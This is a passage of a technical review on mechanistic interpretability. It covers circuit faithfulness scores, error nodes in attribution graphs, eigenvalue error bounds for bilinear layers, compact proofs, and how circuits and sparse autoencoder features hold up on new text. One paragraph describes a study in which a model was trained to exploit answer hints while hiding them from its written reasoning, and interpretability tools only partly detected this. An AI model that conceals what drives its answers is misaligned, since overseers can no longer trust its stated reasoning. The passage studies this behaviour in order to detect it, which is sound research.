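| Values from a corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Constants trained to do the least harm | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The first method looks far better in the middle column, but Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with values from corrupted prompts, which are the conditions the first method was built for. In the model with a known circuit, the first method did slightly worse than the other two. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition on the benchmark.

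### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include a node for the error at each layer and token, $\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$. Edges lead from this error node to later features and to the output, but none lead into it, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. The error nodes make the graph match the model's output however poor the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is, so this match is not evidence that the CLT is good.

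More informative is how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then compute two scores, both of which are best at 1:

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node.
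- The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that come from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Marks and colleagues, for which 0 is best.)

If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.8 however long the path is. But the replacement score falls as the path gets longer, from $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two steps to $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ for four.

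Real graphs behave similarly. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", the example graphs had these scores:

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length may account for most of the difference in replacement scores. On the Copenhagen prompt discussed earlier, the average paths had 2.3 and 3.7 steps, and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ while $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This calculation is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that a CLT can get a better replacement score just by skipping steps, including steps the model really takes.

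Pruning then removes more. For "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues show the same graph at four sizes, and count everything they pruned as error:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Their published diagrams contain even fewer parts. They chose not to score these diagrams because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those for "this is a math problem".

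The scores also don't account for inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off. The graph contains only active features, so it omits this part of the explanation, and the omission doesn't lower the completeness score.

### When errors build up

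An error node keeps its value from the original prompt even when we change an earlier feature, which should also change the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to their 18-layer model and to the graph's version of it. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the model's answer changed, which they take as a sign that their features capture the mechanisms only partly.

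A harder test removes the error nodes and replaces every MLP at once. Each layer's features then receive inputs that contain the errors of earlier layers, and the CLT was never trained on such inputs. In this test, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts, even though its normalised reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. The prompts were fairly hard, chosen so that the model was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors at each layer are enough to produce this result. If each of the CLT's 17 layers independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only $0.96^{17} \approx 50\%$ of the time.

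Transcoders for image models have done much better. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to replace all 12 MLPs in the image transformer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then tested the model on naming the abstract concept behind an icon, such as "angry" for a burning face.

| Measure for CLIP | Result |
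|---|---|
| Variance explained, average over layers | 92.2% |
| Accuracy with the original MLPs | 74.3% |
| Accuracy with all 12 replaced | 72.9% |
| Same top answer as the original | 90.2% |

Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but the top answer changed on 9.8% of the images. Many of those changes must have either corrected a wrong answer or replaced it with another wrong one, neither of which lowers accuracy.

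These transcoders were also barely sparse. Each had 1,024 features active at a time, more than the 768 dimensions of the MLP's output. The 18-layer model's largest CLT used only 88. The CLIP result therefore shows that errors need not ruin a fully replaced model, but it doesn't show that the replacement can work with only a few active features.

Ding and colleagues' circuits were much smaller, with an average of 162 features per image. After removing every feature outside the circuit, they had to restore about 3–4% of the most active ones before the model's score for the concept nearly recovered. They traced only positive contributions, so their circuits leave out any feature that lowers the concept's score.

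### Why the figures don't compare

A value of 0.8 has a different meaning on each measure:

| Measure | What 0.8 means |
|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | The circuit preserves 80% of the task metric, relative to the empty circuit |
| Variance explained | The squared error in the MLP's output is 20% of its variance |
| Graph completeness | 80% of the weighted direct inputs to nodes come from features or tokens |
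| Graph replacement | 80% of the influence on the output traces back to tokens |
| Top-token agreement | The model gives the same top token on 80% of prompts after every MLP is replaced |

No formula converts one of these measures into another. The CLT and the CLIP transcoders had fairly similar reconstruction errors, about 11.5% and 7.8%, but the CLT agreed with the original model's top answer on 50% of inputs and the CLIP transcoders on 90%. The top-neuron substitutes of Shabalin and Piotrowski preserved predictions well but reconstructed the output poorly. Even two figures for the same measure are comparable only if the prompts, the ablation and the number of active features are similar.

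### A guarantee from the eigenvalues

For a bilinear layer, the full eigendecomposition of Pearce and colleagues is exact, so its fraction of variance unexplained is zero on every input. But a person can't read 512 eigenvectors for every output direction, so we have to drop some and check how much they contribute. Their digit classifiers stayed accurate with only a handful of eigenvectors per digit, but that result covers only images of digits. The eigenvalues limit how much the dropped eigenvectors can contribute on any input.

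Suppose we drop a set $D$ of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues all have an absolute value of at most $e$.

1. The error is the sum of the dropped terms, $\sum_{i \in D} \lambda_i (q_i \cdot x)^2$, where $q_i$ is an eigenvector and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue.
2. The squares can't be negative, so replacing each $\lambda_i$ with $e$ can only increase the size of the sum. The error is therefore at most $e \sum_{i \in D} (q_i \cdot x)^2$.
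3. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared dot products over all of them add up to $\|x\|^2$, so those over $D$ add up to no more than that.

Together these steps give

$$|\text{error}| \le e\,\|x\|^2.$$

No smaller bound holds for every input of that length, because an input along a dropped eigenvector with $|\lambda_i| = e$ reaches the bound.

The guarantee may be too loose to use. Suppose the input has 512 dimensions and normalisation makes its squared coordinates average 1, so its squared length is 512. If we drop every eigenvalue of magnitude at most $e = 0.01$, the bound on the error is $0.01 \times 512 = 5.12$. If the eigenvectors we kept contribute a total of 3, the true output could be anywhere between −2.12 and 8.12, so we can't be sure of its sign.

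The actual error would probably be much smaller. Suppose we dropped 500 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues all had size 0.01 and random signs, and the input had a squared dot product of 1 with each eigenvector. The terms would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.22$. But we would need data to check what this estimate assumes about the input's dot products with the eigenvectors.

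For a known input, we can tighten the bound by subtracting the part of the input's squared length that lies along the eigenvectors we kept. If that part is 400 out of 512, the bound falls to $0.01 \times (512 - 400) = 1.12$. But we could also run the layer on a known input and compute the error exactly, so the bound is useful only for inputs that nobody has run.

### Turning explanations into proofs

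The eigenvalue bound is a small proof about a layer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries to prove how accurate a whole model is, using transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, trained to output the largest of several numbers.

Running every input would give the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows quickly with sequence length. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million inputs. An explanation of the model can reduce the computation needed. For example, if a model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can use the weights to show that smaller numbers never outweigh the largest, which covers many sequences at once.

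*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case lower bound on the model's accuracy. A bad explanation can make the bound looser or the proof longer, but it can't make the bound false. The method therefore tests both accuracy and simplicity, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple explanation should give a short computation. The paper lists Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work that uses the method.

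Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can measure the quality of the explanation. Their main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", which are small errors without any pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each one. The 500 dropped eigenvectors above cause the same problem within a single layer. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which in that example would give an error of about 0.22 instead of the worst-case 5.12.

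They left MLPs and normalisation to future work, and their attempts to shorten the proof failed for one part of the attention computation. They also say that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the models. So far, the method is more useful as evidence that explanations can be graded objectively than as a practical way to grade them for a language model.

### What exactness in one layer leaves out

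An exact account of an MLP starts from the vector the MLP receives, so it doesn't explain how attention brought the information there. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they also leave this out, and the omission doesn't lower their completeness scores. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to features for the label "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945, the option with that label, as correct. They later found three features that seem to mark the correct option and that affect the answer, presumably by directing attention to that option.

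Normalisation is a second omission. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the residual stream $h$ by its root-mean-square value. Ignoring the learned scale, the MLP's input is $x = \sqrt{d}\,h / \|h\|$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and so

$$s_u = d\,\frac{h^{\top} Q\, h}{\|h\|^2}.$$

The layer is exactly quadratic in $x$ but not in $h$. For example, suppose the stream for the layer $n \times b$ also contains a third, unrelated feature. The output is $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$ for $h = (1, 1, 0)$ and $3 \times 1/6 = 0.5$ for $h = (1, 1, 2)$. Raising the third feature from 0 to 2 cuts the output by two-thirds, even though every entry for that feature in $Q$ is zero.

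Stacked layers are even harder to explain because the polynomial's degree grows quickly with depth. A bilinear layer's output has degree 2 in its input. A second bilinear layer multiplies those degree-2 terms together, giving degree 4. The maximum degree is therefore $2^L$ after $L$ layers, or 64 after six. Residual connections add lower-degree terms but don't reduce the maximum. With the bilinear attention described earlier, whose output has degree 5, each full layer can multiply the degree by ten.

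The number of coefficients grows much faster than the degree. With 512 inputs, one output direction has 131,328 coefficients at degree 2 and about 2.9 billion at degree 4. An exact polynomial for a deep model exists, but it has too many coefficients for anyone to write out or read.

Analysts therefore have to shorten each layer's explanation before combining them, which also combines their errors. Suppose the eigenvectors we kept in the first layer give 90% of the true value along a direction that the second layer squares. The second layer's result is then 81% of the true value. If the next two layers also square their input, the result falls to 66% and then 43%, even if we keep every eigenvector in those later layers. In a real transformer, the error should usually grow more slowly, because the residual stream also carries the original signal past each layer unchanged.

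## Checking the explanation on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the scores in the previous section came from text similar to the text behind the explanation, so they are weak evidence about other inputs. In the toy layer $n \times b$, the transcoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$ is right on all four binary inputs. A gradient taken at $(1, 1)$ leads to nearly the same formula, since the first-order estimate from that point is

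$$1 + (n - 1) + (b - 1) = n + b - 1.$$

Away from the binary inputs, both go wrong:

| Input $(n, b)$ | Layer, $n \times b$ | Interaction matrix | Transcoder | Gradient from $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

An analyst can recompute the gradient at each new input, which makes it accurate again for small changes. The transcoder would need more features and a wider range of training inputs, and even then it would improve only within that range. Along the line $n = b = t$, a sum of ReLU features eventually grows no faster than $t$, while the layer's output grows as $t^2$. (In a real transformer, normalisation limits how large the inputs can get.)

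The interaction matrix does better here because the layer multiplies its inputs. If the layer computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$ instead, the transcoder would be exact everywhere, and the quadratic formula $n \times b$ would be wrong at $(2, 2)$. We therefore can't conclude from this toy example which method does better on real models.

### Circuits tested on new prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on new kinds of prompt. According to the usual account, this circuit finds all the names in the text, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. The researchers wrote prompts on which this rule should fail. In one version, they added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur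 twice. In another, Mary's name occurs three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured how much higher the model and the circuit scored "Mary" than "John".

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

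The full model becomes less confident on the new prompts, but the circuit hardly does. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to how researchers test the circuit. They replace everything outside it with average values, which removes the information that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the information that "John" is, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and answers "Mary". In the full model, one of the attention heads involved divides its attention between the two repeated names. This flaw could not show up on the original prompts because only one name was repeated.

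When the researchers searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found all the same attention heads, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped with the original circuit. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair as a claim about which parts the model uses, but an analyst who relied on the circuit to predict the model's confidence would have been badly wrong. And because the circuit consists of attention heads, the result is only indirect evidence about explanations of MLPs.

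Automatically discovered circuits passed a milder test. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each model and word set gave 75 circuits. They then tested every circuit on the other bands. The table puts the two rarer bands in one group and the two more common bands in another.

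| Model | Found on rarer words, tested on common ones (% correct) | Found on common words, tested on rarer ones (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 43.1 | 29.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 91.8 | 86.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 92.1 | 71.7 |

All the full models except the smallest were right at least 92.9% of the time on every band. Most of the circuits therefore transferred well, although those found on common words in the largest model did much worse on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were slightly larger, which probably explains the asymmetry. On a subject–verb agreement task, where they were not consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

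In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the connections that either contained, but two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so little of the difference between circuits came from the band. When Makou and colleagues added the connections found on just one band to the core that all bands shared, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. They found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Their tests can detect a real difference, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

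A more lenient test would have hidden most of this. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the selected connections. The stricter test still carries over only a list of connections, because it recomputes all the activations on the new words. Each MLP is a single node in these circuits, so good transfer shows that the same MLPs are needed, but not that a description of what they compute still holds.

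Changing the sentence pattern has a larger effect on which connections a method selects. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a gradient method to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The researchers argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

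Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, because the circuits of Makou and colleagues also differed but still worked on each other's inputs. There is stronger evidence from one case where Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs on one prompt by patching a circuit found on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. Measuring how common such failures are would require testing each template's circuit on all the other templates. Wu and colleagues also examined the weight-sparse code models of Gao and colleagues to see whether sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks.

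Finding a different circuit on new prompts may also mean that the method is unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to repeat circuit discovery on changed data in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about 1 billion parameters. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

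| Data used to repeat the search | Average overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the original data changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Wu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but the averages don't show that paraphrasing is the main problem. The rows are not quite comparable, because the paraphrasing row leaves out subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits in one of the Llama models disagreed with the full model about three-quarters of the time. Either way, an analyst who finds a new circuit on unfamiliar prompts needs to know how much circuits vary on familiar ones before attributing the difference to the prompts.

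### Features and transcoders on new text

SAE features also have a mixed record. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected the features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activation vector. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features classified about 80% correctly and the probe about 90%.

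On other datasets, neither the features nor the probe was reliably better. Both did well at recognising equations with an undefined variable. On questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, a few features did well but the probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere.

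The SAE did contain better features for some of these datasets, but a search on SQuAD did not find them. The failure therefore came at least partly from the examples used to pick features, and retraining the SAE on more text would not necessarily fix it. An analyst who labels a transcoder's features from a narrow set of prompts runs the same risk.

The text used to train the dictionary may matter too. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier findings that SAEs trained on out-of-distribution data often capture quirks of the dataset, and proposes training them on text the model itself generated. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two SAEs for Pythia-70M, one trained on the RedPajama text collection and one on the Pile. It reports both similarities and differences, which it says suggest that SAEs depend heavily on their dataset.

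That comparison can't isolate the effect of the text, because the two SAEs also differed in the number of training tokens (100 million and 8.2 billion), context length and number of active features. Changing only the random seed can also change most of the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. A fair test would be to train several SAEs on each text collection and check whether the features differ more between collections than between seeds.

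None of these experiments tests for the failure that Pearce and colleagues predicted, in which a transcoder fitted to one kind of text fails on another. The closest result is from Bushnaq and colleagues, who found that some transcoders raised the model's loss several times more when the errors in their input vectors were unlike those in training, but the text was the same.

In an online discussion, the researchers who built the XOR network also reported cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) failing on memorised passages. They gave no figures there and could not explain the failure, having expected memorised text to be the simplest case. Memorised text isn't necessarily unfamiliar to a CLT. A passage that a model has memorised has probably appeared many times on the web, so the CLT may have trained on it too. Repeated text can even make a transcoder memorise too much, as Olah's toy layer showed.

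In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar changed the model instead of the text, by training Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The trained model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then applied CLTs trained on the original model to the new one and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of new computation, which they found mainly in layers 20 to 23. But the part of the signal specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change, and they could not use the CLTs to distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. High reconstruction error can therefore result from a change in either the weights or the text, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

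### What an exact formula guarantees

None of the studies described so far compares gradients, transcoders and weight-based explanations on the same unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues write that extracting interactions from the weights "should lead to better, more robust circuits", but they don't measure this. Their best evidence comes from a small image classifier, where adversarial masks exploited pixels that are almost never active.

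The full formula for a bilinear layer, $x^{\top} Q\,x$, matches the layer's output on any text. But a person can read only a few of the formula's terms, and which terms matter depends on the input.

Suppose $Q$ has an eigenvalue of 0.6 for the direction $q_1$ and 0.02 for $q_2$, and its other eigenvalues are zero. The analyst sees that $q_2$ contributes almost nothing on English prose and drops it.

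| Text | $(q_1 \cdot x)^2$ | $(q_2 \cdot x)^2$ | Term kept | Term dropped | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 10 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Program code | 1 | 300 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The shortened explanation accounts for 98% of the output on prose but 9% on code. Normalisation doesn't prevent this drop, because it fixes the length of the input vector, but more of that length can lie along a direction that was unimportant on prose. Both rows are possible with 512 dimensions and a squared length of 512.

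The weights still help once the analyst has the new text, because the analyst can evaluate all the dropped terms on it and would see that $q_2$ produces the missing output. If a transcoder doesn't match its MLP on the new text, the analyst learns that something is missing but not what. Without any information about the new inputs, though, the analyst can't know which small terms to keep. The eigenvalues alone give only the worst-case bound from the previous section.

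A label that fits one kind of text may not fit another, even though the formula still gives the correct output along $u$. Suppose an analyst names an eigenvector "negation" based on children's stories. In program code, the same direction might respond to the logical operator "not", or to something unrelated. The analyst's description of how the layer produced its output could then be wrong.

The weight-based analysis also depends on data through $u$, which in deeper models comes from an SAE. An SAE trained on text without chess may have no feature for a threatened king, so the analyst will have no reason to decompose that direction. The interaction matrices for the existing features can all be exact while none of them describes what the layer does on chess notation. WeightLens has a similar limit, since it describes transcoder features without a corpus but can only describe the features that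 the transcoder learned from its training corpus.

### Correct predictions and faithfulness

In the dispute over the XOR network described earlier, one reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers also wanted a circuit to follow the model's own steps, but they agreed that a faithful substitute should behave like the model on other data, and they were interested in testing this on language models.

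An explanation that correctly predicts the model's outputs is enough for someone who only wants to forecast them, but someone who wants to edit the model also needs it to match the intermediate steps. Suppose a model computes $3 \times 4$ by repeated addition, with running totals 3, 6, 9 and 12. If we change the 6 to a 7, the model answers 13. A circuit based on a memorised multiplication table has no running total, so we can't use it to predict the effect of that change.

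Much of the disagreement disappears if explanations must predict the effects of changes inside the model as well as its behavior on new inputs. The right ablation can then distinguish two circuits that agree on every output. A wrong prediction is clear evidence against an explanation, but a correct one supports it only to the extent that rival explanations predict something else.

### A test protocol

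A fair comparison of the three approaches needs a model to which all of them apply. A bilinear transformer trained on mixed text would do, because one can compute gradients through its MLPs, train transcoders on them and decompose their weights. The explanations could be built from English prose alone and then tested as follows:

1. *Fix the explanation.* Before running any new text, write down the features, their labels, the connections and the threshold for leaving things out. For gradients, decide whether the claim concerns stored scores or the procedure of recomputing them. For circuits, also check stability on the original data. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8. Allow each method the same number of parts for a person to read.
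2. *Choose the shifts beforehand.* A sensible series goes from rarer words to new sentence patterns, then to program code and chess notation. Include only kinds of text that the original model handles well, so that a failure of the explanation can't be confused with a failure of the model. Also set aside some English prose that none of the methods has used.
3. *Predict outputs and ablation effects.* For each input, predict $s_u(x)$ and the change in it when a particular feature or direction is removed. Include some ablations that should have no effect. The predictions should come from the shortened explanation, since the full bilinear formula would be right by construction.
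4. *Compare with the original model.* Carry out the ablations there, not in the substitute, and compare the errors on new text with those on the unused prose. Count overshooting as an error, because a circuit that is 2.6 times as confident as the model has not explained it. Random circuits of the same size give a useful baseline.

In the last step, the fraction of variance unexplained can be higher on the new inputs even when the transcoder's error is the same. Suppose its average squared error is 2 on both prose and chess, while the variance of the MLP's output is 20 on prose and 4 on chess. The fraction of variance unexplained is then 0.1 on prose and 0.5 on chess. Researchers should therefore also report the absolute error and the effect on the model's predictions.
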